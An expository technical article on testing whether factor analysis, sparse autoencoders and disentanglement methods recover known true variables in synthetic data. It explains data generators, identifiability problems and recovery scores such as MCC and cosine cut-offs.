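# Validating proxy training objectives against known ground truth in synthetic data

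## Why good reconstruction does not show that the true variables were found

Many methods in statistics and machine learning look for a simpler set of variables behind a large table of measurements, in the hope that these variables produced the data. Researchers usually do not know the true variables, so they fit the model using a substitute objective, most often how closely it reproduces the measurements. They can check this substitute with synthetic data. They invent the variables, compute measurements from them, fit the model to the measurements alone, and compare the variables it finds with the invented ones. The invented variables and the rules that turn them into data are the ground truth.

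### Thurstone's boxes

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone ran an early check of this kind around 1940. He worked on factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many test scores by a few underlying variables called factors. To test the method, he applied it to boxes instead of people. He made up the length, width and height of 20 boxes and computed 20 scores for each box from those three numbers. The scores include the square, logarithm and exponential of each dimension, the areas of the faces, the volume and the long diagonal (listed in the documentation for the R package fungible, *Generate Thurstone's Box Data From length, width, and height box measurements*).

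In *Second-Order Factors*, Thurstone (1944) recalled analysing the correlations as if he did not know what each score measured. He found three factors, which was the right number, but none of them, as first extracted, matched length, width or height. This was partly because his method placed the first axis through the middle of all the scores. Thurstone noted that such an axis can serve as a measure of overall size, since large boxes tend to be large in every direction. He called the initial axes arbitrary because they depend on the analyst's choice of factoring method.

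A better fit could not have corrected them. Write s for the scores of one box, f for its factors, and A for the table of loadings, which holds the weight of each factor in each score. The model reproduces s as Af. Now take any rotation matrix T. Multiplying T by its transpose T′ gives the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged, so

Af = A(TT′)f = (AT)(T′f) = Lg

Here L = AT is the rotated table of loadings, in the notation of Browne (2001), *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, and g = T′f holds the rotated factors. Both sides of the equation reproduce the same scores with the same error, so measuring more boxes would not help tell the two sets of factors apart. Suppose there are two factors, length and width, and the axes turn by 45 degrees. The new factors are (length + width)/√2, roughly size, and (width − length)/√2, roughly shape. A score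 that had loadings of 1 on length and 0 on width now has loadings of 0.71 on the first new factor and −0.71 on the second.

Thurstone chose the rotation by looking for "simple structure", meaning a table of loadings with many zeros. His first rule, in Browne's list, is that every score should have a zero loading on at least one factor. The box data nearly satisfy this rule. Of the 20 scores, nine depend on one dimension, nine on two, and only the volume and the long diagonal on all three. After rotation to simple structure, the factors were easy to recognise as length, width and height, but finding them depended on an assumption about zeros that happened to suit the boxes.

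Thurstone pointed out that the volume and two ratios between the sides would also describe a box. Length, width and height are the true variables here because he computed the scores from them.

People often confuse a second set of boxes with the invented ones. The fungible R documentation's *R matrix for Thurstone's 26 hypothetical box attributes*, despite its title, quotes Thurstone's 1947 textbook as saying that his laboratory actually measured these thirty boxes, from which he then computed 26 scores. (Browne also calls them hypothetical.) Their dimensions are harder to recover. Thurstone recovered all three by rotating the axes by hand, but according to Browne the standard automatic rotations, varimax and direct quartimin, fail on these data. The criteria behind these rotations give their best value to a table in which each score depends on a single factor, but 23 of the 26 scores depend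 on two or three. A criterion may therefore favor one rotation over all others even though that rotation is wrong.

In 1967 J. S. Armstrong invented 63 metal boxes with 11 measurements, all of them functions of five variables: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. His fictional analyst extracted three components that accounted for 90.7% of the variance, but density and cost per pound, which are unrelated, ended up on the same component. Armstrong took this as a warning against building theories out of factor analysis. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, instead blamed the analyst for using principal components where factor analysis was appropriate and for choosing the number of components by a poor rule of thumb. Better choices would probably have helped, but the analyst could not have told from the 90.7% that anything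 was wrong.

### What training minimises

A proxy objective is the quantity that training minimises in place of the real aim. Its usual core is the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between a data vector x and the model's reconstruction x̂. Researchers tend to report it as explained variance,

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where E stands for the average over the data. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a model that always returns the average data vector scores 0.

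Most of the recent evidence on proxy objectives concerns the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that rewrites each data vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. The list is the dictionary. The code for an input records which directions are active and how strongly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form, with a code z of m entries and dictionary directions d₁ to dₘ:

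z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b_dec

The matrix W_enc and the offsets b_enc and b_dec are learned along with the dictionary, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. L0 is the number of nonzero entries in z, averaged over inputs. For each input the loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The second term penalises a code with many or large entries, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to squared error. Training normally holds every direction at length 1, since otherwise the model could double the directions and halve the code, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some designs do not use the penalty. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026, *SynthSAEBench*).

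The sparsity term in an SAE works roughly like Thurstone's simple structure, in that it favors some rotations over others that fit the data equally well. Rotating the dictionary and the code together doesn't change the squared error, but it mixes active entries with inactive ones, which usually raises the sparsity penalty. Thurstone wanted zeros in the loadings, so that each score would depend on few factors, while an SAE has them in the code, so that each input uses few directions. Either assumption may be false of the process that made the data, and a low reconstruction error is little evidence that it holds.

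Variational autoencoders, common in work on images, are trained to minimise reconstruction error plus a different second term. The encoder turns each input into a probability distribution over a short code, and the decoder reconstructs the input from a code drawn at random from that distribution. The second term penalises the distance between the distribution and a fixed reference, usually a bell curve with independent coordinates.

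### Language models come without an answer key

A language model turns each token of text, a word or part of a word, into long vectors of numbers called activations. Researchers who interpret the model want to know which features those numbers encode, but the individual coordinates are often a poor guide. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes applying a random linear transformation M to a model's word vectors and its inverse M⁻¹ to the weights that follow. The two cancel, as in the boxes example, so the model is identical even though all its coordinates are different.

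Unlike the boxes, a language model can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When they were rarely active, it represented more features, with some interference between them. The team used synthetic features because it had no ground truth for real ones.

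*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argued that if activations are sparse sums of overlapping directions, a method that learns sparse sums might recover those directions. It treated the search for features as sparse dictionary learning, a problem well known since the 1990s. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model.

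Interpretable features are not necessarily the true ones, however, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) attributes the reliance on sparsity and reconstruction to the lack of such a list, and observes that most work on better SAEs mainly tests whether reconstruction has improved at a given sparsity. It also gives an extreme case where both metrics look ideal. An SAE of unlimited width could store one direction for every activation vector it might encounter. Its L0 would be 1 and its reconstruction perfect, but it would be a lookup table that explains nothing about the model.

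Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that progress on SAEs comes from many small comparisons, in which each new variant is judged by substitute scores and later work builds on the winner. If the scores rank the variants wrongly, researchers put effort into changes that only look like improvements. An experiment by Korznikov and colleagues gives reason to take this risk seriously. They trained four SAE designs on synthetic data built in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features whose activity ranged from common to very rare. Explained variance was about 0.71, but three of the four designs recovered between 7% and 9% of the features.

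### The test, step by step

That experiment follows a general procedure. Chanin's study, an audit of the scores used to compare SAEs, shows all of its parts.

1. Choose the variables. Chanin used the 16,384 invented features of SynthSAEBench, each with its own direction and its own rate of activity.
2. Generate the data. Each data vector is the sum of the directions active at that moment, multiplied by random strengths, plus a constant offset.
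3. Train without showing the variables. The SAEs received the data vectors and never the directions behind them.
4. Score recovery. The researcher matches learned units to true features and measures how well they agree, ignoring order, sign and scale where these are arbitrary.
5. Compare with an oracle, a model built by hand from the true features. Chanin's trained SAEs had room for 4,096 units, so the oracle's dictionary was the first 4,096 true directions, and its code was their exact activity. SAEs with random weights marked the other end of the scale.

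Factor analysts developed much the same procedure decades ago. Tucker, Koopman and Linn (1969), in *Evaluation of Factor Analytic Research Procedures by Means of Simulated Correlation Matrices*, used simulated data because real data offered no true solution for comparison. The test is deliberately lenient. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call theirs a lower bound, since the data have exactly the structure that SAEs assume. A design that fails under those conditions is unlikely to work on a real language model, but it may still fail there even if it passes.

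Poor recovery has three possible causes. First, several sets of variables may fit the data equally well and give the objective the same value, as with the rotations of Thurstone's factors. Theorems on identifiability establish which further assumptions would remove the tie. Second, the objective may have a better value at a wrong answer than at the true one, as happened with varimax on the thirty boxes. Third, the true answer may have the best value, but training may miss it because the algorithm stops at a solution that no small change can improve. Factor analysts know this problem well. In his comparison of rotation methods, Browne started from 20 random positions to see whether they all led to the same solution.

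When a trained model has found variables other than the true ones, comparing its training objective with the oracle's on the same data helps to identify the cause. If the two values are equal, the data and the objective do not determine which variables are correct. If the trained model's value is better, the objective is at fault. If the oracle's value is better, this suggests that training fell short. However, an oracle like Chanin's copies its code directly from the generator, whereas an SAE has to compute the code from x in a single simple step, so it may be that no SAE of that design could reach the oracle's value, however long it trained.

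Without ground truth, researchers can at least check whether separate training runs learn the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from real language models, using 5 million to 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, reconstruction after 50 million tokens was very close to that of the 500-million-token run. But in one SAE design, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a feature from the 500-million-token run, and 29% of those learned from 50 million did.

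Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two such runs converge on the same dictionary as the amount of data grows if four conditions hold: the runs share an objective, the average loss on the sample approaches its true average, training reaches the best value of the objective, and all solutions with that value have the same dictionary apart from the order of its entries. The last two conditions rule out failed training and data that leave the answer open. None of the four requires the shared dictionary to be the true one. If they all hold but the objective has its best value at a wrong dictionary, both runs will converge on that dictionary.

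## How synthetic data with known variables are generated

Thurstone computed his box scores from three invented numbers per box. Generators for testing SAEs similarly use invented variables, but thousands of them, and most combine the variables by addition.

### The sparse linear generator

Suppose there are N features in a space of D dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build their data in four steps, extending a scheme common in research on dictionary learning.

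1. Draw the directions. For each feature, draw D numbers from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and divide them by the length of the vector they form. The result is a direction vᵢ of length 1, which stays fixed for the whole dataset.
2. Decide which features are active. Feature i has a firing rate pᵢ, the probability that it is active in any one sample. Set aᵢ to 1 if it is active and to 0 if it is not.
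3. Draw the strengths. Each active feature gets a strength cᵢ from a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation. Negative values become zero.
4. Add up the active directions, plus a constant offset b:

x = a₁c₁v₁ + a₂c₂v₂ + … + a_N c_N v_N + b

Take three features in two dimensions. The draws (1.5, 2.0), (−1.2, 0.9) and (0.48, 0.14) have lengths 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so the directions are v₁ = (0.6, 0.8), v₂ = (−0.8, 0.6) and v₃ = (0.96, 0.28). Suppose the first and third features are active, with strengths 5.5 and 4.5, and the offset is (0.3, 0.4). Then

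x = 5.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 4.5 × (0.96, 0.28) + (0.3, 0.4) = (7.92, 6.06)

The SAE receives only the pair (7.92, 6.06). The researcher keeps the three directions and the true code, (5.5, 0, 4.5).

Earlier versions were smaller. Elhage and colleagues drew feature strengths uniformly between 0 and 1 and usually gave all features the same firing rate. They did not assign directions to the features, because they wanted to see which directions a small network would learn. In 2022, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, drew twice as many random directions as dimensions and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the sums. Korznikov and colleagues objected that tests with about two features per dimension are too easy, since SAEs for language models often have 32 to 256 dictionary entries per dimension, so they used 32 features per dimension. In one version of their data, every feature is active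 0.625% of the time, and in the other, the rates range from about 0.0003% to 6%. Both versions have about 20 active features per sample.

### Five properties that make recovery harder

**Overlap.** When there are more features than dimensions, the feature directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity of two vectors of length 1 is their dot product, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 or −1 when they lie on the same line. In the example, v₁ and v₃ have a similarity of 0.8, v₂ and v₃ of −0.6, and v₁ and v₂ of 0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso summarise the overlap in a whole dictionary by the mean maximum cosine similarity. They take each feature's largest absolute similarity to any other feature and average these values. Here that is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3, or 0.73.

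Overlap makes a feature's strength hard to measure. Subtracting the offset from the sample and taking the dot product with v₁ gives 9.1 instead of 5.5, because the third feature contributes 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6. Overlap can also hide which features are active. The same sample equals 4.125v₂ + 11.375v₃ plus the offset, so even an SAE with the correct dictionary could reconstruct it perfectly from the wrong pair. A penalty on the sum of the strengths would favour the true code, with a sum of 10 against 15.5 for the wrong one, but a limit of two active units would allow both.

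Random feature directions overlap much less in realistic numbers of dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso approximate the mean maximum similarity of N random directions in D dimensions as √(ln N / D). This gives 0.11 for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, but they report 0.15. The usual estimate for the largest of N random values, √(2 ln N / D), gives 0.16 and is probably the better guide. Under this estimate, increasing the number of features to a million raises the overlap only to 0.19, while halving the number of dimensions instead raises it to 0.22. The same estimate gives about 0.4 for the data of Korznikov and colleagues.

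**Correlated activity.** Concepts that occur together in text are likely to be active together in a language model, so the independent draws in step 2 are unrealistic. To make features correlated, the generator can draw one number gᵢ per feature from a standard bell curve, with chosen correlations between them, and make feature i active when gᵢ exceeds a threshold. The threshold alone sets the firing rate. For example, 5% of a standard bell curve lies above 1.645, so a feature with that threshold is active in 5% of samples whatever its correlations. If the numbers for two such features have a correlation of 0.5, both features are active in about 1.2% of samples, compared with 0.25% if they were independent.

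A full table of correlations among 16,384 features would have 134 million distinct entries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid it by computing every gᵢ from a small set of shared random variables, with random weights, plus a part unique to the feature. This is the model of factor analysis, used here to produce correlations instead of explaining them. (Conjecture's generator also started from correlated bell curves.)

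A unit pointing between two correlated features reconstructs both fairly well, so an SAE can lower its error by merging the two, especially if it has too few units for all the features.

**Hierarchy.** A golden retriever is a dog and a dog is an animal. To imitate this, the generator arranges features in trees and sets a child's strength to zero whenever its parent is inactive. It can also scale the child's strength by the parent's, so a parent 20% stronger than usual makes its child 20% stronger too.

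A single unit can then represent both a parent and its child. Suppose their directions are at right angles and both are active with strength 5. Two separate units would need a total strength of 10, while one unit pointing halfway between them needs only 7.1. An SAE that learns such a unit for the child may leave the parent's own unit inactive whenever the child is active, which researchers call feature absorption. Scaling the child's strength by its parent's makes the combined unit fit better, because the ratio between the two strengths then varies less.

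Sibling features can be mutually exclusive, as when an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. When several exclusive children of one parent are active in the same sample, the generator keeps one at random and switches the others off. This probably also favors absorption. If two siblings were active at once, the units that combine each sibling with the parent would count the parent's direction twice, and exclusivity prevents this error.

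Both tree rules lower the firing rates, so the generator corrects for them in advance. Suppose a parent is active 10% of the time and each of its four exclusive children should be active 2% of the time, or in 20% of the cases where the parent is active. Drawing each child at 20% would make it active too rarely, because clashes between siblings remove some of the draws. The generator multiplies the 20% by 1 plus the expected number of active siblings (here 1 + 0.6 = 1.6) and draws each child at 32%. After the clashes, each child is active in 19.7% of the parent's cases, close to the 20% target.

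**Unequal firing rates.** Word frequencies follow a power law, with a few very common words and mostly rare ones, and concept frequencies may too. Synthetic data can imitate this by making each feature's firing rate pᵢ roughly proportional to 1/i^α, where i is the feature's rank and a larger α makes the rates fall more steeply. Rare features then contribute little to the average squared error, so representing them reduces it only slightly. More data would not change this, since a feature with a firing rate of 0.05% already appears about 100,000 times in 200 million samples.

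### SynthSAEBench-16k

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso combine all five properties in SynthSAEBench-16k, a fixed configuration that lets researchers compare SAE designs on the same data.

| Setting | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 768 | Same as Pythia-160m, a small open language model |
| Length of data vectors | 28 on average, standard deviation 5 | Matched to layer 10 of Pythia-160m |
| True features | 16,384 | Compromise with the speed of generation |
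| Mean maximum cosine similarity | About 0.15 | Follows from the features and dimensions; compared with a guess for Gemma-2-2B |
| Firing rates | 40% down to 0.05%, power law with α = 0.5 | Shape suggested by natural data, numbers chosen |
| Active features per sample | About 34 | Follows from the rates and the tree rules |
| Mean strengths | 5.0 for the most common feature, 4.0 for the rarest | Chosen |
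| Hierarchy | 128 trees, four exclusive children per parent, three levels below the root | Chosen |
| Correlations | 25 shared variables with small weights | Chosen |

Each tree has one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, which makes 85 features per tree and 10,880 in all. The remaining 5,504 features belong to no tree. The recommended SAE has 4,096 units, fewer than the number of true features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the same of SAEs for language models. According to their documentation, about 25 of the 34 features active in a sample are among the 4,096 most frequent, which leaves about nine without a unit in an SAE of this size.

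Only the length of the data vectors was measured on a real model, and it constrains the other settings weakly. By Pythagoras's theorem, 34 nearly perpendicular features of strength 4.8 add up to a vector of length √34 × 4.8 ≈ 28, but so do 136 features of strength 2.4.

The match on feature overlap is even looser. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would overlap about as much as those in their synthetic data, but nobody knows whether that model has a billion features. They say they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the hierarchy or the overlap.

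With the chosen weights, the numbers gᵢ of two features are only weakly correlated, typically at around 0.05 in either direction. If two features are each active in 5% of samples and their numbers have a correlation of 0.05, both are active in 0.31% of samples, barely more than the 0.25% for independent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that hierarchy and overlap matter more in these data.

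Some of the configured firing rates are also impossible. The rarest of the 128 roots has four children, each configured to fire at roughly 40% of the root's rate. Only one child can be active at a time, and only when the root is active, so the children's rates cannot add up to about 160% of the root's. This doesn't affect the ground truth, because the generator records which features are active in every sample, but anyone who needs the actual firing rates should measure them in the data rather than take them from the configuration.

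Researchers can take the correlations from real text instead of guessing them. After removing very common words such as prepositions, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses as features the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 20 lines or paragraphs, a feature is 1 if its word occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A small network then learns to compress these 10,000 numbers into far fewer dimensions and reconstruct them, and in doing so gives each word a direction.

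When the network had few dimensions, or a penalty on large weights, it gave related words overlapping directions. "December" then helped to reconstruct "Christmas", so some of the interference was useful. In SynthSAEBench-16k, the directions are random, so which features overlap is unrelated to which ones occur together. If directions in language models also follow co-occurrence, then even if the benchmark has a realistic amount of overlap, that overlap is between the wrong features.

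### Rendered images

In research on images, a program draws a scene from a short list of settings, called factors, such as the shape, size and position of an object. The methods under test, mostly variational autoencoders, receive the pixels and should learn a disentangled representation, in which each factor has its own entry.

Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) generated *dSprites* by drawing a white square, ellipse or heart in 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. They described the set as a unit test, a programmer's term for a small check of one function. Burgess and Kim (2018) built *3D Shapes Dataset*, usually called Shapes3D, the same way, from images of a coloured object in a room. It combines 10 hues each for floor, wall and object with 8 sizes, 4 shapes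 and 15 viewing angles, which makes 480,000 images. According to *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (2024), Cars3D has 17,568 images of cars made from computer-aided design models, and its factors are the type of car and the horizontal and vertical viewing angles.

The pixels depend on most of these factors in a nonlinear way, so a model has to undo the drawing program to recover them. In the sparse linear generator, the average of two data vectors is a sum of features with their strengths halved. But the average of two pictures of a square in different places shows two grey squares, not one white square halfway between them. The images are easier in another respect, since a picture in dSprites has 4,096 pixels and only five factors that vary, so there is no need for superposition. However, sparsity doesn't help a model find the factors, because every factor has a value in every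 picture.

In the original dSprites the factors determine every pixel. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, made three versions in which they do not:

- Color-dSprites multiplies each colour channel by a random number between 0.5 and 1.
- Noisy-dSprites fills the background with random noise.
- Scream-dSprites uses a random patch of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* as the background, shifts its colours at random, and shows the shape by inverting the pixels it covers.

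Versions of dSprites such as Color-dSprites contain variation that is missing from the list of factors. In Color-dSprites, colour affects the pixels just as position does, so a model that devotes an entry of its code to colour represents a real cause of the image that the ground truth leaves out.

A few datasets use photographs. *DAVA* (2023) describes MPI3D, which has a version with real pictures of a physical set-up and a simulated version with the same factors. Researchers can therefore switch from rendered to real images while keeping the ground truth.

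Scoring a model against known factors can be unfair when images with different labels look almost the same. In dSprites, for example, a square looks almost the same after a quarter turn, and an ellipse after a half turn, even though the orientation labels differ. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) gives this problem as one reason for introducing a new dataset, FactoShapes. Its other reasons concern the fixed grids of values in existing datasets. If only the object's size and hue vary in Shapes3D, there are just 8 × 10 = 80 images, whereas FactoShapes can generate any number of images with continuous values for the chosen factors. FactoShapes also combines the colour and outline of each shape as a simple product, so researchers can calculate in advance how much a change in either factor should alter the pixels.

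### When the generator and the model share an assumption

The sparse linear generator builds in the assumption behind SAEs, so the test is partly circular as well as lenient. Good recovery is not evidence that a language model contains such features. Adding correlations and hierarchy makes the data harder for SAEs, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose these properties because earlier work had already found that they cause problems, and acknowledge that real networks may have others that nobody has thought to include.

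The assumptions also differ between designs. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) derives them from the rule that decides when a unit is active. A ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from the rest. A TopK SAE needs concepts to lie at different angles, and since it always uses the same number of units, it suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions. In the paper's tests, SAEs missed some concepts that were arranged in other ways. The choice of generator can therefore favour one SAE design over another, as well as SAEs in general.

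There is some evidence that language models arrange some concepts along curves and curved surfaces. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found this in activations for days, colours and ages in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They built a generator that produces data with this structure, though they do not claim that real networks follow it exactly. It chooses a few shapes, such as circles and spheres, picks a point on each and adds the points together. The usual generator is the special case in which every shape is a straight ray from the origin.

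When a feature is a circle, there is no obvious correct solution for the SAE to find. A small group of units could span the circle's plane and be active at every point on the circle, or many units could each cover a short arc. Both solutions can reconstruct the circle well, but neither has one unit per feature, so a score that pairs each unit with a single true direction does not apply. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features to their generator but expect evaluation to be difficult.

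The image datasets also share an assumption with variational autoencoders, that the factors are independent. The penalty in these models usually favours codes with independent entries, and the factors are exactly independent in a dataset that contains every combination of their values once. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) introduced five variants of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D to test what happens when two factors are correlated, such as object size and viewing angle. Methods that favour independent entries failed to separate the correlated factors, even though the drawing program and the list of factors had not changed.

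## How recovery of the true variables is scored

After training, the researcher compares the true features with the learned units. Each feature and each unit has a direction and a record of when it was active. Some scores compare the directions and others compare the records. Scores also differ in how they pair features with units.

### Order, sign and scale

The order of an SAE's units is arbitrary. Reordering them doesn't change the reconstruction or the loss, so it shouldn't change the recovery score either. The length of a direction is also arbitrary, so researchers compare directions using cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them.

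Whether sign is arbitrary depends on the model. In factor analysis, a factor can run from short to long or from long to short, as long as its loadings flip too. An SAE with a ReLU has no negative entries in its code, so a unit pointing away from a feature can only subtract that feature. Korznikov and colleagues use the signed cosine, which gives such a unit −1, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the absolute value, which gives it a perfect 1. The choice probably matters little in practice, because a unit that pointed the wrong way would reconstruct badly and training would correct it.

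### Comparing directions

Suppose there are N true directions f₁ to f_N and L learned directions w₁ to w_L, all of length 1. Let sᵢⱼ = |fᵢ · wⱼ| be the absolute cosine similarity of feature i and unit j. Researchers compute four scores from the table of these values:

average over features = (1/N) × the sum over features i of the largest sᵢⱼ

average over units = (1/L) × the sum over units j of the largest sᵢⱼ

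MCC = (1/min(L, N)) × the sum of sᵢⱼ over the matched pairs

uniqueness = (number of different features that are the best match of some unit) / L

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) matches each feature with at most one unit, and each unit with at most one feature, so that the total similarity is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds this matching efficiently without trying every possible one, which would be impossible with thousands of units.

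Take three true features at right angles to each other, and an SAE that has learned f₁ and f₃ correctly but has a second unit lying mostly along f₁:

| Learned unit | Similarity to f₁ | Similarity to f₂ | Similarity to f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = f₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| w₂ = 0.9f₁ + 0.436f₂ | 0.9 | 0.436 | 0 |
| w₃ = f₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average over units is high, at (1 + 0.9 + 1)/3 = 0.967, even though f₂ has no good match. The average over features is lower, at (1 + 0.436 + 1)/3 = 0.812, because it includes f₂. The MCC is also 0.812. It pairs w₂ with f₂, although w₂ is closer to f₁, because pairing w₂ with f₁ would leave w₁ paired with f₂ at a similarity of 0. Uniqueness is 2/3 because w₁ and w₂ both have f₁ as their best match.

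MCC and the average over features differ when several features share their nearest unit. Suppose the units are (f₁ + f₂)/√2, f₃ and a second copy of f₃. The merged unit has a similarity of 0.71 to both f₁ and f₂, so the average over features is 0.80. MCC matches each unit to only one feature, so either f₁ or f₂ is paired with a copy of f₃, at a similarity of 0, and the score is 0.57.

MCC doesn't penalize missing features when there are fewer units than features, because it divides by the smaller of the two numbers. An SAE with a single correct unit has an MCC of 1. An SAE with the 4,096 units recommended for SynthSAEBench-16k could also score 1 while 12,288 features had no unit. Surplus units can go unpenalized too. When a model has more units than true variables, *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark for methods that look for causal variables, scores only the best-matching units.

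### The score of a random dictionary

A dictionary that has learned nothing still scores above 0. In the 100-dimensional data of Korznikov and colleagues, a single random direction typically has a cosine within about 0.1 of zero with any given feature, but the nearest of 3,200 random directions has a much higher cosine.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the exact distribution. The squared cosine of two random directions in D dimensions follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (D − 1)/2. If F is its cumulative distribution function, the probability that N random directions all have an absolute cosine below x with a given feature is F(x²) to the power N. For N = 3,200 and D = 100, this probability reaches one half at x = 0.36, or at 0.34 if only positive cosines count. An average of about 0.35 over features is therefore no evidence of learning in these data. (The rougher estimate of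 0.4 given earlier for these data is somewhat too high.)

The chance level depends strongly on the number of dimensions. In SynthSAEBench-16k, which has 768 dimensions, a random unit has a similarity of only about 0.15 to the closest of the 16,384 features. In two dimensions, five random directions typically include one with a similarity of 0.98 to any given feature. A score that would be outstanding for an SAE is therefore not evidence of recovery in the smallest toy models. One-to-one matching lowers the chance level a little, because two features cannot be matched to the same unit. The simplest way to find the chance level for a particular experiment is to score a random dictionary of the same size.

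### Cut-offs and the K-SVD test

Many researchers count a feature as recovered if its similarity to the nearest unit exceeds a cut-off. Korznikov and colleagues use 0.8. In 100 dimensions, chance almost never produces such a match, so the count expected by chance is near zero, unlike the averages.

A cosine cut-off of 0.8 allows an angle of up to 37 degrees, so a unit equal to 0.8f₁ + 0.6f₂ would just pass, even though it contains a good deal of the wrong feature. A cut-off of 0.9 allows up to 26 degrees, so w₂ in the table passes. A unit that merges two perpendicular features equally has a similarity of 0.71 to each and fails both cut-offs. But if the two features have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, a unit halfway between them has a similarity of 0.95 to each and passes both.

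In *K-SVD*, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) applied a much stricter criterion. K-SVD is an algorithm that learns a dictionary, a set of directions called atoms, by alternating between finding a sparse code for each signal and adjusting the atoms to fit the signals better. To test it, they drew 50 random atoms in 20 dimensions and generated 1,500 signals, each a sum of three atoms with random weights. They ran the test without noise and at signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 20 and 30 decibels, meaning that the signal had 10, 100 or 1,000 times the power of the noise. They also gave the algorithm the correct number of atoms per signal.

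For each true atom, Aharon and colleagues found the closest learned atom and counted a success if the absolute cosine between the two was above 0.99, which allows an angle of up to about 8 degrees. They repeated every test 50 times and counted the successes out of 50 atoms. K-SVD recovered more atoms than the two older algorithms they ran on the same data, although one of these came closer to K-SVD when the dictionary had only 30 atoms and training lasted longer.

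Later repetitions show how much such results depend on the conditions. *Overcomplete Dictionary Learning with Jacobi Atom Updates* (2015) tested a faster variant of K-SVD on data of the same size. With three atoms per signal, the variant recovered 86% to 90% of the atoms on average, but with five the figure ranged from 12% to 95% across the conditions tested. In *ℓ1-K-SVD* (2014), K-SVD recovered fewer than 20% of the atoms when trained on only 200 signals.

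Percentages from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same cut-off. *Dictionary learning* (2018) also requires 0.99, whereas *Efficient Dictionary Learning via Very Sparse Random Projections* (2015) counts anything above 0.95. A count also doesn't show how accurate the successful matches are. In the 2018 paper, one setting of the algorithm converged faster but produced less precise atoms, and the lower precision showed up only in the average distance between learned and true atoms.

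An average similarity doesn't show how match quality varies across features. In the 100-dimensional data, an average of 0.8 could mean that every feature has a mediocre match, or that 70% of the features have a perfect match and the rest are at the chance level. Reporting the whole distribution of similarities would distinguish the two cases.

### Firing at the right times

A unit can point in the right direction and still be active in the wrong samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also treat each unit as a detector of the feature whose direction it matches best. They count the unit as firing whenever its code entry is above zero, and compute three numbers:

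precision = samples where both are active / samples where the unit fires

recall = samples where both are active / samples where the feature is active

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a feature is active in 500 of 10,000 samples, and its unit fires in 600, including 450 of those 500. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.82. Accuracy would be a poor substitute because a unit that never fired would be right in 95% of samples.

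The chance level of F1 depends on how common the feature is. A unit that fires in every sample has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the feature's firing rate p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). This is 0.57 for a feature active 40% of the time, the highest rate configured in SynthSAEBench-16k, but only 0.001 for one active 0.05% of the time. Like the average above, the mean F1 is taken over units, so it does not account for features that no unit recovers. In the worked example, w₂ would count as a detector of f₁, and the missing f₂ would not affect the result.

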